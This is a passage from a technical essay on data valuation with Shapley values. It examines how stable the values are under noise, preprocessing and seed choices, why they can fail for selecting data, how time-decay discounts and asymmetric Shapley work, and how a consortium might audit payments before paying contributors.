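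Some of the contributions Zahn and colleagues have in mind would not appear in any column. They give the example of a theorem in combinatorial chemistry that makes a drug target possible twenty years later, which in turn supplies data for a model. If the theorem was never in the training set, no coalition can add or remove it. Even for data in the training set, a utility function can only count purposes that someone has thought to test. The weights Zahn and colleagues propose also depend on somebody's choices. One factor is whether anyone has verified the data, with a suggested score of 0.8 to 0.9 for peer-reviewed publications and 0.2 to 0.3 for data that only its contributor vouches for. These scores may well be sensible, but they measure trust in the data, not its worth to a field.

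Diehl and Wilson argue that the axioms have practical authority only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the hypothetical models. They suggest recording how the valuator arrived at the utility function, choosing it by consensus, or having regulators in each field limit the acceptable choices. A consortium can also fix the training algorithm, the metric, the error costs, the smallest trainable coalition and the weights before anyone computes a value. A biased valuator then has far fewer options to search for a result they prefer. Contributors can still push for choices that favor them, since a chemist knows without seeing the matrix that a higher weight on chemistry will increase their credit.

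## Testing whether the values are stable enough to use

Even after a consortium agrees on the metric, the algorithm and the error costs, whoever runs the calculation still has to draw the validation set, fill in missing blood pressures and pick a random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a training run. Few contributors would want these details to decide their pay. The obvious test is to vary one detail at a time, recompute the values and see how much the payments change.

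### Noise in the validation set

In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (July 2026) added random noise to the features of validation examples and left the training data unchanged. They used KNN-Shapley with five neighbours. More noise consistently moved the values towards zero, both on a synthetic data set with two overlapping classes and on records of credit card defaults. The average value fell, the spread narrowed and fewer training examples had positive values.

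KNN-Shapley depends on the order of the training examples by distance from each validation example, and noise changes that order. Suppose a classifier with $K=1$ diagnoses a patient who has the disease. The training examples, from nearest to farthest, are W (disease), X (healthy), Y (disease) and Z (healthy). The algorithm starts with the farthest example, which gets $1/N$ if its label matches the patient's and 0 otherwise. Each nearer example gets the same value as the next farther one if their labels agree. If they disagree, the $k$-th nearest example gets $1/k$ more when its own label is right and $1/k$ less when it is wrong.

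| | W | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record, W nearest | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy record, X nearest | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

W loses more than half its credit even though the training data hasn't changed. The total falls from 1 to 0 because the classifier now gets the patient's label wrong. The revised utility that Shen and colleagues used gives different numbers but depends on the order of the neighbours in the same way.

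The values drift towards zero partly because they add up to the model's total gain. If noise makes the validation cases harder to classify, that gain falls, and so does the average value. This doesn't affect contributors who share a fixed pot, since halving every value leaves their shares unchanged. But the relative values also changed, which does affect their shares. W was worth two and a half times as much as Y before the noise and the same as Y after it.

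Shen and colleagues call a validation example a boundary example if its five nearest neighbours have mixed labels. Noise pulled the training values close to zero when they used a single boundary example, but the values kept their signs and shrank only a little when the single example was away from the boundary. With pairs of validation examples from different classes, the number of training examples with positive values fell by about 700 when neither validation example was near the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 for the other two combinations. A training example that helps with one class tends to hurt with the other, so many of these values were probably near zero to begin with. Such sign changes would have little effect on payments unless the contract treats negative values differently.

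The paper's correction handles the two kinds of validation example separately. For training example $i$, let $s_i^{\text{near}}$ and $s_i^{\text{far}}$ be its average noisy values on validation examples near the boundary and away from it, and let $\lambda$ be the share of validation examples near the boundary. The corrected value is

$$\tilde s_i = \lambda\left[\mu_{\text{near}} + \alpha_{\text{near}}(s_i^{\text{near}}-\mu_{\text{near}})\right] + (1-\lambda)\left[\mu_{\text{far}}+\alpha_{\text{far}}(s_i^{\text{far}}-\mu_{\text{far}})\right] + b$$

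Each $\mu$ is the group's average over all training examples. Each $\alpha$ rescales the group's values to the spread they had without noise, and $b$ shifts all the values so that the original fraction is positive. On the synthetic data and six real data sets, including speech sounds, newsgroup posts and credit card defaults, the corrected values were much closer to the noise-free ones in spread and in the number of positive values.

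That result is weaker than it seems, because the correction uses those same two statistics as its targets. The correction also can't be used to identify who gained or lost credit through the noise. Stretching a group's values keeps their order, so if W and Y have become equal, they stay equal. Adding $b$ to every value breaks efficiency. Computing $\alpha$ and $b$ also requires the values from a clean validation set, and an analyst who had those values would use them instead. The correction might help where a hospital adds noise to protect patients and is willing to release a few summary statistics from the clean records, but I would not call the results fair payments without further evidence.

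Even a clean validation set is only a sample, so values calculated from it have sampling error. When the utility is an average over validation cases, each contributor's value is also an average, with one term per case. If a hospital's value is 3 points of accuracy on 400 cases, and the terms have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{400}=1$ point, a third of the value. An analyst who has kept the terms can calculate the standard error without training another model.

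### Preprocessing and random seeds

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, tested the effects of common fixes for missing data, which most analysts apply without much thought. They took nine complete tables with between 417 and 1,600 training examples, deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, and applied twelve standard methods, ranging from dropping incomplete rows to predicting the missing entries with a random forest. The model was always logistic regression, the metric was accuracy, and the split between training and validation data stayed fixed.

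The rankings from Shapley estimates, leave-one-out and Banzhaf all changed between every pair of repair methods. The paper's most detailed example uses a survey of contraceptive choices with 1,178 training examples and 30% of the entries missing in the affected columns. Shapley rankings after deleting those columns had a Kendall correlation of 0.32 with rankings after predicting the missing entries from the other columns, which means the two rankings put about a third of all pairs of examples in opposite orders.

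Naggita and LaChance call the rank changes significant because every correlation was below 1 with $p<0.05$. But a small $p$-value here is evidence that two rankings are related, and doesn't show whether they differ by more than chance. The Shapley values were also sampling estimates, so two runs on identical data would disagree somewhat. To interpret the correlation of 0.32, we need to know the correlation between such runs. A value of 0.9 would mean that nearly all the disagreement came from the preprocessing, while 0.4 would mean that very little did.

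The Banzhaf result is relevant because Wang and Jia proposed that value partly to get steadier rankings across training runs. Naggita and LaChance computed it for only two of the nine data sets, according to the longer version of their paper. Their result is consistent with Wang and Jia's, because changing the random seed adds noise to the same utilities, while deleting a column changes the utilities themselves. Averaging over more coalitions can reduce the noise, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the effect of deleting a column.

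Leave-one-out had particularly large rank changes on a diabetes data set with 154 validation patients. Accuracy on those patients can only change in steps of 0.65 percentage points, so removing one patient from the training data probably leaves it unchanged most of the time. Many training patients would then have the same value, which makes their ranking easy to change.

To measure the effect of the seed, an analyst has to keep everything else fixed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment on Shapley values for a model's input features, which divide credit for a prediction among features such as age and blood pressure. Across 50 models trained with different seeds but the same training and test data, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. When the split into training and test data also changed with each seed, the figure was 37%. Someone who had run only the second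 version might have attributed all of the instability to the seed. The same design can be used to test Shapley values for training data, although these percentages apply only to input features.

The random seed can affect data values through both the training of the models and the random orders of contributors that are drawn. Drawing more orders reduces the error from sampling them. To reduce the error from training, the analyst can train each coalition's model several times and average the scores, but this multiplies the computation.

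### Dependence on the other contributors

A contributor's value also changes when somebody else joins or leaves. In the earlier example, A and B held identical data and each received 10 points. If B withdraws, A receives 20. Both values are correct, but A would be unwise to treat the 10 points as a price for the data.

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, gave an early answer to this dependence. They imagine that the other examples are random draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and average over the draws:

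$$\nu(z;\mathcal{D},m) = \mathbb{E}_{B\sim \mathcal{D}^{m-1}}\left[\phi(z; B\cup\{z\})\right]$$

Here $\phi(z; B\cup\{z\})$ is the ordinary Shapley value of example $z$ among $m$ examples. The result, distributional Shapley, equals the expected gain from adding $z$ to a random data set of random size. A seller can therefore estimate it without seeing the buyer's data.

The test used four data sets. Buyers held 100 or 500 examples, and a seller offered each buyer the same number of additional examples. The seller's estimates generally ranked the examples in much the same order as the buyers' own Shapley values. Even where the rank correlation was only about 0.6, the two sides roughly agreed on the value of the whole package.

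The paper also has two stability theorems. Both assume that replacing one example in a training set of size $k$ changes the utility by at most $c/k$ times the distance between the old example and the new one. Under the first, two examples at distance $d$ differ in value by at most about $c\,d\,(\ln m)/m$, which is useful because individual values also shrink roughly like $1/m$. The second bounds how much an example's value can change when the distribution changes. This bound is about $2c$ times the distance between the old and new distributions, and it doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. With a thousand examples, it would allow a change much larger than a typical value unless the two distributions were nearly identical.

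Distributional Shapley suits a seller who wants a list price for a typical buyer. It suits a consortium of hospitals less well, because hospitals with different patients are not random draws from one distribution, and because the values add up to the total gain only on average. The consortium can instead recompute the ordinary values with each contributor left out in turn to check their stability. This needs no further training if the consortium has stored the utility of every coalition.

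### What a list of scores leaves out

Values that pass all these checks may still be useless for some purposes, such as data selection. A buyer with a limited budget, for example, may want to keep only the examples with the highest values. Data selection needs more information than dividing credit does.

A set of $n$ contributors has $2^n-1$ non-empty coalitions but only $n$ Shapley values, so many different sets of utilities must give the same values. For example, A, B and C each received 10 points when A and B held copies, and they would also receive 10 each if each of them added 10 points to every coalition they joined.

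| Coalition | A and B hold copies | Each adds 10 to any coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 |
| A and C | 30 | 20 |
| B and C | 30 | 20 |
| All three | 30 | 30 |

A buyer who can afford two data sets should avoid taking both A and B in the first case but can take any two in the second. The buyer can't tell which case applies from the values 10, 10 and 10.

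*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), uses the same example on another scale and generalises the point. It shows that for any list of Shapley values and any two different subsets, one utility function consistent with the list gives the first subset the higher utility, and another gives it to the second. If a procedure uses only the Shapley values to pick the better subset, its worst-case chance of being right when the first is better and its worst-case chance when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The result extends to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

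This is a worst case over all possible utilities, and it assumes that the analyst knows only the values. Someone who estimated them by sampling has already trained on thousands of coalitions and can look up some of the answers. Real learning algorithms also don't produce arbitrary utilities, so the practical question is which of the utilities they do produce cause problems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues identify a class that doesn't. A utility is a monotonically transformed modular function if it has the form

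$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is increasing. Swapping a lighter example for a heavier one then never lowers the utility of any coalition, so the heavier example has at least as high a Shapley value. The $k$ highest-valued examples are the $k$ heaviest, which is the best choice for every $k$. Some kernel methods, which classify a case by a weighted vote of the training examples, have this form when the utility is correctness on a single validation case.

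No fixed weights fit the example with copies, because B's data is worth less once A's is included. B alone beats C alone, so B would need a larger weight than C, but A with C beats A with B, which would require the opposite.

In their experiments with logistic regression on clean data, selection by Data Shapley did about as well as the average random subset, sometimes slightly worse, and fell well short of the best of 50,000 random subsets. After they flipped many of the training labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. This fits the theory, since adding a mislabelled example to almost any subset is worse than adding a correct one. Success on deliberately corrupted data is therefore weak evidence that Data Shapley can choose well among decent records.

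One proposed check reuses the coalitions already sampled. The analyst fits a function of the form above to their utilities and measures the remaining error relative to the utilities' variance. In tests on 200 versions of each data set with different amounts of label noise, selection tended to be good when this error was small, but its quality was hard to predict when the error was large. The check works best for comparing versions of similar data and is less reliable across different fields.

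### Coverage and duplicates

Tian and colleagues relax the requirement that scores get every comparison right. They call a utility $u$ "Shapley-informative" at size $m$ if, for a random subset $M$ of that size,

$$\Pr\left[\,|u(M)-f(\hat u(M))|\le\epsilon\,\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat u(M)$ is the sum of the Shapley values in $M$, and $f$ is some function that translates this sum into a utility. In words, the sum predicts the subset's utility to within $\epsilon$, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$. Accuracy over a whole validation set usually fails this test, since totals hide which cases each example helps with.

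Correctness on one validation case does better as a utility. Tian and colleagues prove a bound on its failure rate, assuming that each training example either never hurts or never helps with that case. On wind data, the assumption failed in about 0.025% of sampled additions for the median training example. Adding one example rarely flips a prediction, so a low rate was likely anyway. The rate among additions that did flip a prediction would be more informative.

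The remedy mentioned earlier, a selection method called NASH, adds one example at a time, looking for the subset that maximises $\sum_v -\exp(-\lambda\,\hat u_v(M))$, where $v$ runs over the validation cases and $\lambda$ sets how quickly further help with a case loses value. In the main experiments, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every subset size, with logistic regression and with the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. Someone who has already computed Shapley values and wants to select data should probably use NASH or something similar.

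Duplicates make the problem easy to see. *When do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026) studies utilities with diminishing returns, where more data never hurts and an example never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Even then, choosing the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values can capture as little as about $1/k$ of the best achievable utility.

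In an example based on their construction, a training set has eleven groups of ten identical examples. One example from the first group adds 9 points of accuracy, one from any other group adds 8.9, and further copies add nothing. The Shapley value divides each group's points equally among its ten members, so each example is worth 0.9 in the first group and 0.89 in the others. The ten examples with the highest values are therefore the ten copies in the first group, which together add 9 points. One example from each of ten groups, including the first, would add 89.1.

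Those values are a reasonable way to divide credit, because each group receives exactly what it adds and its members share that amount equally. They fail when used to choose whose data to keep, so a consortium that pays by Shapley value may still need another method for that decision.

Patel and colleagues also show when scores do work for selection. They use a measure of redundancy called curvature:

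$$\kappa = 1-\min_i \frac{v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)}$$

With diminishing returns, $\kappa$ is 0 if no contributor adds less when others are included, and 1 if some contributor becomes entirely redundant. The $k$ contributors with the highest Shapley values achieve at least $1-e^{-(1-\kappa)^2}$ of the best utility possible with $k$ contributors, which is 63% at $\kappa=0$, 22% at $\kappa=0.5$ and 0% at $\kappa=1$. Actual results may be much better. Calculating $\kappa$ requires only each contributor's score alone and the score without each contributor.

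Adding data to a small training set often doesn't bring diminishing returns. A classifier trained only on healthy patients improves a lot when the first sick patient is added. In tests on census records and handwritten digits, these jumps in performance became smaller as the training set grew. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend removing duplicates and making sure the data covers the relevant cases before scoring it, preferably by cluster or source.

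Naggita and LaChance give a real example of poor coverage. They valued a set of handwritten digits with a quick approximation of the Shapley value and dropped the lowest-valued fifth, and the model's accuracy fell. Each digit made up about 10% of the original data, but fives made up only 0.2% of what remained and fours 3.3%.

### An audit before paying

The checks can be short if the analyst plans them before computing the first value.

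| Vary | How | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Repeat the calculation with nothing else changed | Average payment and range for each contributor |
| Validation set | Resample the cases and add realistic measurement error | Standard errors and changes in payment |
| Preprocessing and model | Try every alternative that the contributors consider acceptable | Highest and lowest payment for each contributor |
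| Membership | Leave out one contributor at a time | Effect on everyone else's payment |
| Selection, if planned | Remove duplicates, then compare the chosen subset with random ones of the same size | Performance on fresh test cases, and which groups lost data |

A consortium can use Naggita and LaChance's DValCards as a template for the written record. A card describes the data, the preprocessing, the valuation method, the metric and the resulting values, and includes a flowchart showing when in the process the valuation took place. The consortium should add the seeds, the number of sampled orders and the payment ranges from the table.

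There is no standard threshold for stopping a payout, so the contributors should agree on one before they know who would benefit. A tenth of the average payment seems a sensible starting point. In the hospital example, that would be \$30. Switching from squared error to its square root moved A's payment by \$73, so the payout would stop. The consortium should also stop the payout if a value changes sign and the contract treats negative values differently.

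If payments change with the random seed, more sampling or repeated training should stabilize them. If they change with the preprocessing or the metric, more computation only makes the estimates under each choice more precise, and the contributors have to agree on which preprocessing and metric to use. If they can't agree, Naggita and LaChance suggest setting prices in advance, independently of any learning algorithm or performance metric.

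## Deciding whether older data should count for less

Time can affect the division of credit in several ways. Data has an age, counted from the day it was collected. Contributors join in some order, which limits who could have copied from whom. Training uses each example at a particular point in the run. These times can easily differ. For example, a hospital may join a consortium today with X-rays from 1995, and the training run may use them in its last hour. The objection from Zahn and colleagues is about age, since it compares a fifty-year-old result with an experiment from yesterday.

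### Stale data and current test cases

When the validation set consists of recent cases, outdated data already receives a lower value, so the limit applies only where older and newer data have equal marginal contributions. Records from before a change in treatment may lower accuracy on current patients, which can make their value negative.

However, if the validation set is a random tenth of everything the consortium has collected since 1976, old data gets credit for improving predictions on old cases, although nobody will use the model on them.

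Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested how quickly such evaluations go out of date. They trained a separate language model on each year of three large web collections and tested every model on every year. Models did worse the further the test year was from their training year, especially when the test text was newer than the training text. Another experiment compared models trained on all the web text up to some date with models trained on only the last five years of it. The model that scored better on the latest year's text also did better the following year in 97% of cases. When the models were compared on five-year-old general web text, this fell to 51%, about chance. On biomedical and scientific papers, old evaluations worked about as well as new ones. Shapley values are computed from the same kind of score, so an old validation set probably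 distorts them in the fields where old evaluations are unreliable.

How much old data helps also depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated language models month by month on 114 web crawls from 2013 to 2024. Some models trained only on the newest crawl each month, while others divided each month's training equally among all the crawls so far. Including the old crawls lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 5% on questions about mathematics and 3% on the manual for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It raised perplexity by about 4% on general programming questions and 13% on the manual for PyTorch, a library first released in 2016. Crawls from before 2016 could hardly have helped with PyTorch, but they were the most useful ones for mathematics, which no discount that grows with age would reflect. A current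 validation set for each subject captures both effects without requiring a discount rate.

### A fifty-year-old result and yesterday's experiment

Suppose the validation set is current and the two results still add the same amount to every coalition. Should the older one earn less?

Zahn and colleagues call the older result "foundational" and the newer one "incremental", which suggests that the older one deserves more credit. Yet their remedy, a discount for age, can only lower the older result's weight. If the older result deserves credit for making later work possible, that credit depends on which result came first, and the discount doesn't provide it.

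The better arguments for a discount concern the future. A buyer who wants people to keep collecting data has a reason to pay extra for new records, because next year's price can still affect what they collect. That is a sensible use of money, but it has no bearing on which data helped the present model. A consortium that expects to use the model for years may also worry that the old data will soon stop being useful. In the example, though, there is more evidence of lasting value for the fifty-year-old result than for yesterday's experiment, because the old result still helps after many changes in its field.

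I see little reason to discount older data just for its age when the contributions are equal. It may make sense to predict which contributions will last, but that requires evidence about the field, and a date alone is weak evidence.

### Exponential decay

Zahn and colleagues multiply each sample's training weight by

$$T = e^{-\delta\,\Delta t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is its age in years and $\delta$ is the decay rate. The weight halves every $0.69/\delta$ years. At their suggested rate for mathematics, 0.001, a fifty-year-old result keeps 95% of its weight. At their rate for fast-moving machine learning research, 0.1, it keeps less than 1%. These are training weights, not Shapley values, but the paper suggests that they could also serve as a multiplier for Shapley-style values.

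The suggested rates are assumptions, but Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) measured some rates using Reddit posts in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*. They trained a small language model on 100 megabytes of old posts, tested it on newer ones, and calculated how much new text would have produced an equally good model. If 50 megabytes would have been enough, the old posts had lost half their value.

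| Material | Basis | Rate per year | Half-life in years | Weight left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | Assumed | 0.001 | about 700 | 99% |
| Established science | Assumed | 0.01 | about 70 | 90% |
| Fast-moving machine learning | Assumed | 0.1 | about 7 | 37% |
| Breaking news | Assumed | 0.5 or more | 1.4 or less | under 1% |
| Reddit, history | Measured | 0.004 | 169 | 96% |
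| Reddit, technology | Measured | 0.054 | 12.8 | 58% |
| Reddit, all topics | Measured | 0.084 | 8.2 | 43% |
| Reddit, world news | Measured | 0.233 | 3.0 | 10% |

The measurements support using different rates for different subjects, but the assumed rate for news is more than twice the measured one. Reddit dates only from 2005, so the 169-year half-life for history is an extrapolation. The decline was also uneven. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015, as the American presidential campaign began, and the value of hockey posts rose and fell with the season.

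A single decay rate also doesn't account for the amount of data. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) considers a model trained on an unlimited supply of old text. The model would learn the old language perfectly but still make errors on current text, because the language has changed. A finite amount of current text would train an equally good model. The value of an old archive is therefore limited, however large it is, but exponential decay reduces the value of every archive by the same fraction. A rate measured on 100 megabytes would discount an archive a thousand times larger by too little.

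For a result that crosses subjects, such as a physics result used in machine learning, Zahn and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the decay curves for the field it came from, the field that uses it and the type of connection between them. They have not tested this, and someone would still have to choose the weights. With equal weights on established science and machine learning and none on the connection, a fifty-year-old result would keep 31% of its original weight, compared with 61% under the rate for established science alone and 1% under the rate for machine learning alone.

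### What a discount does to everyone's share

In the example where A and B held identical data and C held something different, each received 10 of the 30 points. Suppose C's data is old and a decay factor halves its value to 5. The values now add up to 25, so the division no longer satisfies efficiency. The buyer could keep the remaining 5 points and so pay less for a model that is no worse. Or the consortium could scale the values back up to 30, which gives C 6 points and A and B 12 each. A and B would then each gain 2 points without contributing anything new.

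Exponential decay also leaves each contributor's share of a fixed pot unchanged as the existing data sets age. If A's data is ten years newer than C's and the decay rate is 0.1 per year, C's weight is 37% of A's today and will still be 37% in thirty years, when both data sets are far out of date. C's share falls only when somebody joins with newer data.

Discounting older data can also count the same loss twice. Suppose C's data was worth 20 points on cases from the year C collected it and is worth 10 on today's cases. Its Shapley value on a current validation set is already 10. Halving that for age leaves 5, a quarter of the original value, although the data has lost only half its usefulness. The Reddit rates measure the same loss that a current validation set already includes, so they should not be applied to Shapley values computed on one.

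The discount raises the value of harmful data by moving it closer to zero. A batch of mislabelled scans with a value of −10 rises to −5 if it is old enough, so under a contract that charges for negative values, its owner would pay less because the errors are old.

### Evidence from artificial drift

Zahn and colleagues tested decay on a data set of 178 wines, classified into three types. They corrupted 30% of the samples, divided the data into five periods and made older labels increasingly likely to be wrong. They used a decay rate of 0.1 and ran 30 trials at each level of drift.

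| Label drift | Error without decay | Error with decay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The paper emphasises the improvement at 30% drift. But if decay corrected for stale labels, it should also have helped at 20%, where it did slightly worse. In the paper's main experiment on the same wines, 100 trials left an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way for the method with decay. With 30 trials it would be about 1.6, so luck could account for much of a single gain of 1.8 points. However, decay also improved a variant that ignores contributors' credentials when they look unreliable, from 15.0% to 13.3% at 30% drift, and Zahn and colleagues report that it helped this variant at every level of drift from 10% up.

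In tests that shifted the measurements instead of the labels, decay raised the error by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The old samples still had correct labels, so giving them less weight threw away useful information. A hospital that replaces its scanner faces this kind of shift, while one whose diagnostic criteria have changed is closer to the case of stale labels, even though the two hospitals' data could have identical dates.

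### Temporal-Decay Shapley

Pang, Mi and Chen (2026), in *Temporal-Decay Shapley*, build the discount into the Shapley formula. Their method measures each example's age $\Delta t_i$ back from a reference date, usually that of the newest training example, and turns it into a weight $w_i = e^{-\lambda\Delta t_i}$. It then trains on random orders of examples as usual and multiplies each marginal contribution by $w_i$ before averaging. Since $w_i$ is the same for every coalition, it comes out of the average as a factor:

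$$\phi_i^{\text{TDS}} = w_i\,\phi_i$$

The result is the ordinary Shapley value times a discount, so anyone who has the ordinary values can compute it without further training. It has the drawbacks of any such discount, including the missing points and the smaller penalties for old errors.

An improved version uses $w_i = e^{-\lambda\Delta t_i^{\,p}}$. The decay speeds up with age when $p$ is above 1, which suits data with something like an expiry date, and slows down when $p$ is below 1.

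The multi-scale version computes values at three decay rates, so that recent events and long-term patterns can both count. It adds up the three values and divides the sum by their variance plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which favours examples whose value depends little on the rate. Unfortunately, a larger Shapley value also makes that variance larger. If an example's three weights have sum $W$ and variance $V$, its exact value is

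$$\phi_i^{\text{MS}} = \frac{W\phi_i}{V\phi_i^2+\varepsilon}$$

This score rises with $\phi_i$ only up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/V}$ and then falls. For two examples of the same age, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the one with an ordinary value of 1 gets 21.4, while the one with an ordinary value of 2 gets 12. Measuring accuracy in percentage points instead of fractions can also push values past the turning point. The formula is therefore unsuitable for setting payments, even if it has merits for ranking examples.

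Pang and colleagues tested the three versions on data about forest cover, wind, electricity and traffic, using 1,500 examples from each and two simple classifiers. They first flipped some training labels and checked whether the affected examples received low values. Ordinary Shapley estimates were best or tied for best in five of the eight comparisons, which Pang and colleagues attribute to random label errors having little to do with time.

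The discounted values did better in the other test, which removed the highest-valued examples first and measured how fast performance fell. The multi-scale version produced the steepest fall, or tied for it, on every data set and measure. On the traffic data with logistic regression, its weighted accuracy drop was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for ordinary Shapley estimates.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from better judgement of age. By the paper's figures, three of the four data sets span 0.01 days, about a quarter of an hour, which is too short for the daily and weekly cycles it describes. The fourth, the traffic data, covers 62 days. Discounting also concentrates the removals on the newest examples, which may resemble one another, so the model may lose all its data from one period. A comparison with removal by date alone would have helped. Even a convincing result would support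 using the discount to choose data, but it would not show that the owners of older examples had been overpaid.

### A discount on rounds of training

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SI-ChainFL*, also discount for time, but their discount doesn't depend on when anyone collected the data. Railway and weather stations train a shared forecast of passenger numbers without exchanging their records. After each round $t$ of $R$ rounds, the system computes a Shapley value $\phi_i^{(t)}$ for each station from a mixture of accuracy on rare surges, data diversity and data quality. The final score is

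$$\Phi_i = \sum_{t=1}^{R}\omega_t\,\phi_i^{(t)}, \qquad \omega_t \propto e^{-\lambda(R-t)}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{R}\omega_t = 1$$

With 100 rounds and a rate of 0.1, for example, the last seven rounds would carry half the weight. A station that supplied ten-year-old records in the last round would get full weight for that round, while one that supplied yesterday's records in the first round would get almost none. Zhao and colleagues justify the discount by pointing out that passenger surges are sensitive to time. That is a reason to discount records by their age, but the formula discounts them by when they were used in training.

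The weights add up to 1, so the stations' scores add up to a weighted average of what the rounds produced, and the time discount itself doesn't lose any credit. The experiments don't show whether the discount helps, because they compare the system with and without its whole incentive scheme and its blockchain, and never remove the discount alone.

### Discounting the test cases instead

A consortium that cares about the present can put the weights on the validation cases and leave the contributors' values alone. Let $v_y(S)$ be the utility of coalition $S$ on cases from year $y$, and let the weights $\omega_y$ add up to 1, with more weight on recent years. By linearity,

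$$v(S)=\sum_y \omega_y\,v_y(S) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i=\sum_y \omega_y\,\phi_{i,y}$$

The result is an ordinary Shapley value for a weighted utility, so it satisfies all four axioms and the values add up to the total without rescaling. Suppose C's data is worth 16, 12 and 8 points on test cases from the last three years, oldest first, and each year counts twice as much as the one before. C's value is then 10.3, compared with 12 if the years count equally. C loses credit because its data has become less useful. Data of the same age that was still as useful as before would lose nothing. Contributors also have no reason to misdate their records, since only the dates of the test cases matter.

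Using only the latest year of validation data makes the estimates noisier. If a validation set of 400 cases covers four years evenly, the latest year has only 100 cases, which doubles the standard error. Spreading the weight over several years is a compromise, and some evidence supports it. Across 19 language models and 12 dated benchmarks, Thomas and colleagues found that the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. With monthly scores, which are noisier, the latest month alone cut the error by about a fifth, and forecasts that also used earlier months did better still. These were forecasts of whole models' scores, so a consortium would need to check whether its contributors' values behave the same way.

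Sometimes there are no recent cases to use. For a model that predicts ten-year survival, the newest patients with a known outcome began treatment a decade ago. An explicit decay rate may then be the only way to account for changes since. Estimating that rate from how the hospital's own older records have lost value would be safer than copying one meant for a whole scientific field.

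## Deciding whether earlier contributors should receive more

A consortium may ignore how old the data is and still care who contributed it first. Suppose hospital A spends a year collecting scans, and hospital B copies them and joins the consortium later. The two sets of scans are equally old and equally useful, so any discount for age would affect both hospitals equally.

### Risk, originality and late but essential data

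In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier contributors should receive more. They consider a project that trains its model as data comes in and pays only once the model reaches a target accuracy. Whoever joins first risks never getting paid, while someone who joins just before the target is reached takes almost no risk. Early contributions can also persuade others to join if they are waiting to see whether the project will succeed. Chen and colleagues limit their argument to data that keeps its value, such as medical records.

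Zheng and colleagues are more concerned with original data. A copy, a rotated image or the output of a generative model depends on the data it came from, but not the reverse. This argument concerns who derived their data from whom, and joining dates are poor evidence of that. If B joins with copies of A's data before A joins, B has taken the early risk, but A still did the original work.

Paying earlier contributors more can be unfair to people whose data is late but essential. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first contributor raises a model's accuracy from 0 to 0.8 and a later one raises it from 0.8 to 0.99. Paying each for the gain on arrival would give the first contributor about four times as much, even if doctors would not use a model that is wrong a fifth of the time. A specialist hospital may also be late because it took the time to get its patients' consent. If being late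 reduces its payment too much, it may submit worse data sooner or not contribute at all.

If the utility doesn't depend on time, symmetry rules out rewarding contributors for joining earlier. In that case, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values don't depend on joining dates either, because changing a joining date doesn't change any marginal contribution. A consortium that wants to reward people for joining earlier has to make the utility depend on time or give up symmetry.

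### Asymmetric Data Shapley

Zheng and colleagues give up symmetry. Their method, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts the contributors into a sequence of groups $D_1, \dots, D_T$ and averages marginal contributions only over the orders that respect this sequence. Everyone in $D_1$ joins before anyone in $D_2$, and so on, while the order within each group is random. For a contributor $i$ in group $D_t$, with $U_{t-1}$ standing for all the earlier groups together, the value is

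$$\phi_i^{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{S\subseteq D_t\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|D_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(U_{t-1}\cup S\cup\{i\}) - v(U_{t-1}\cup S)\right]$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula applied within one group, with all the earlier data already included. If there is only one group, it reduces to Data Shapley. The values within each group sum to the gain from adding that group to the earlier data, $v(U_t)-v(U_{t-1})$, so the values across all groups still sum to the total gain.

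In the example where A and B held identical data worth 20 points and C's different data added 10, each contributor received 10. If B copied A, the consortium can put A and C in the first group and B in the second. A then receives 20, C still receives 10 and B receives nothing.

The amount of money at stake can be large. Zheng and colleagues prove that if a broker copies every contributor's data once and adds the copies to the training set, the ordinary Shapley value gives the broker half of the total. Each copy gets the same value as its original by symmetry, and the total stays the same because training minimises the average error, which copying every example does not change. Similarly, a broker who added nine copies of everything would receive 90%, which gives dishonest contributors a reason to copy data. Asymmetric Data Shapley gives the copies nothing if the originals come first.

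Grouping also reduces the computation. Thirty contributors form about a billion coalitions, but if they are in five groups of six, the formula uses only about 300 of them. Zheng and colleagues give an exact version for nearest-neighbour classifiers that takes time proportional to $N\log N$ for each test case, as KNN-Shapley does.

### What the experiments test

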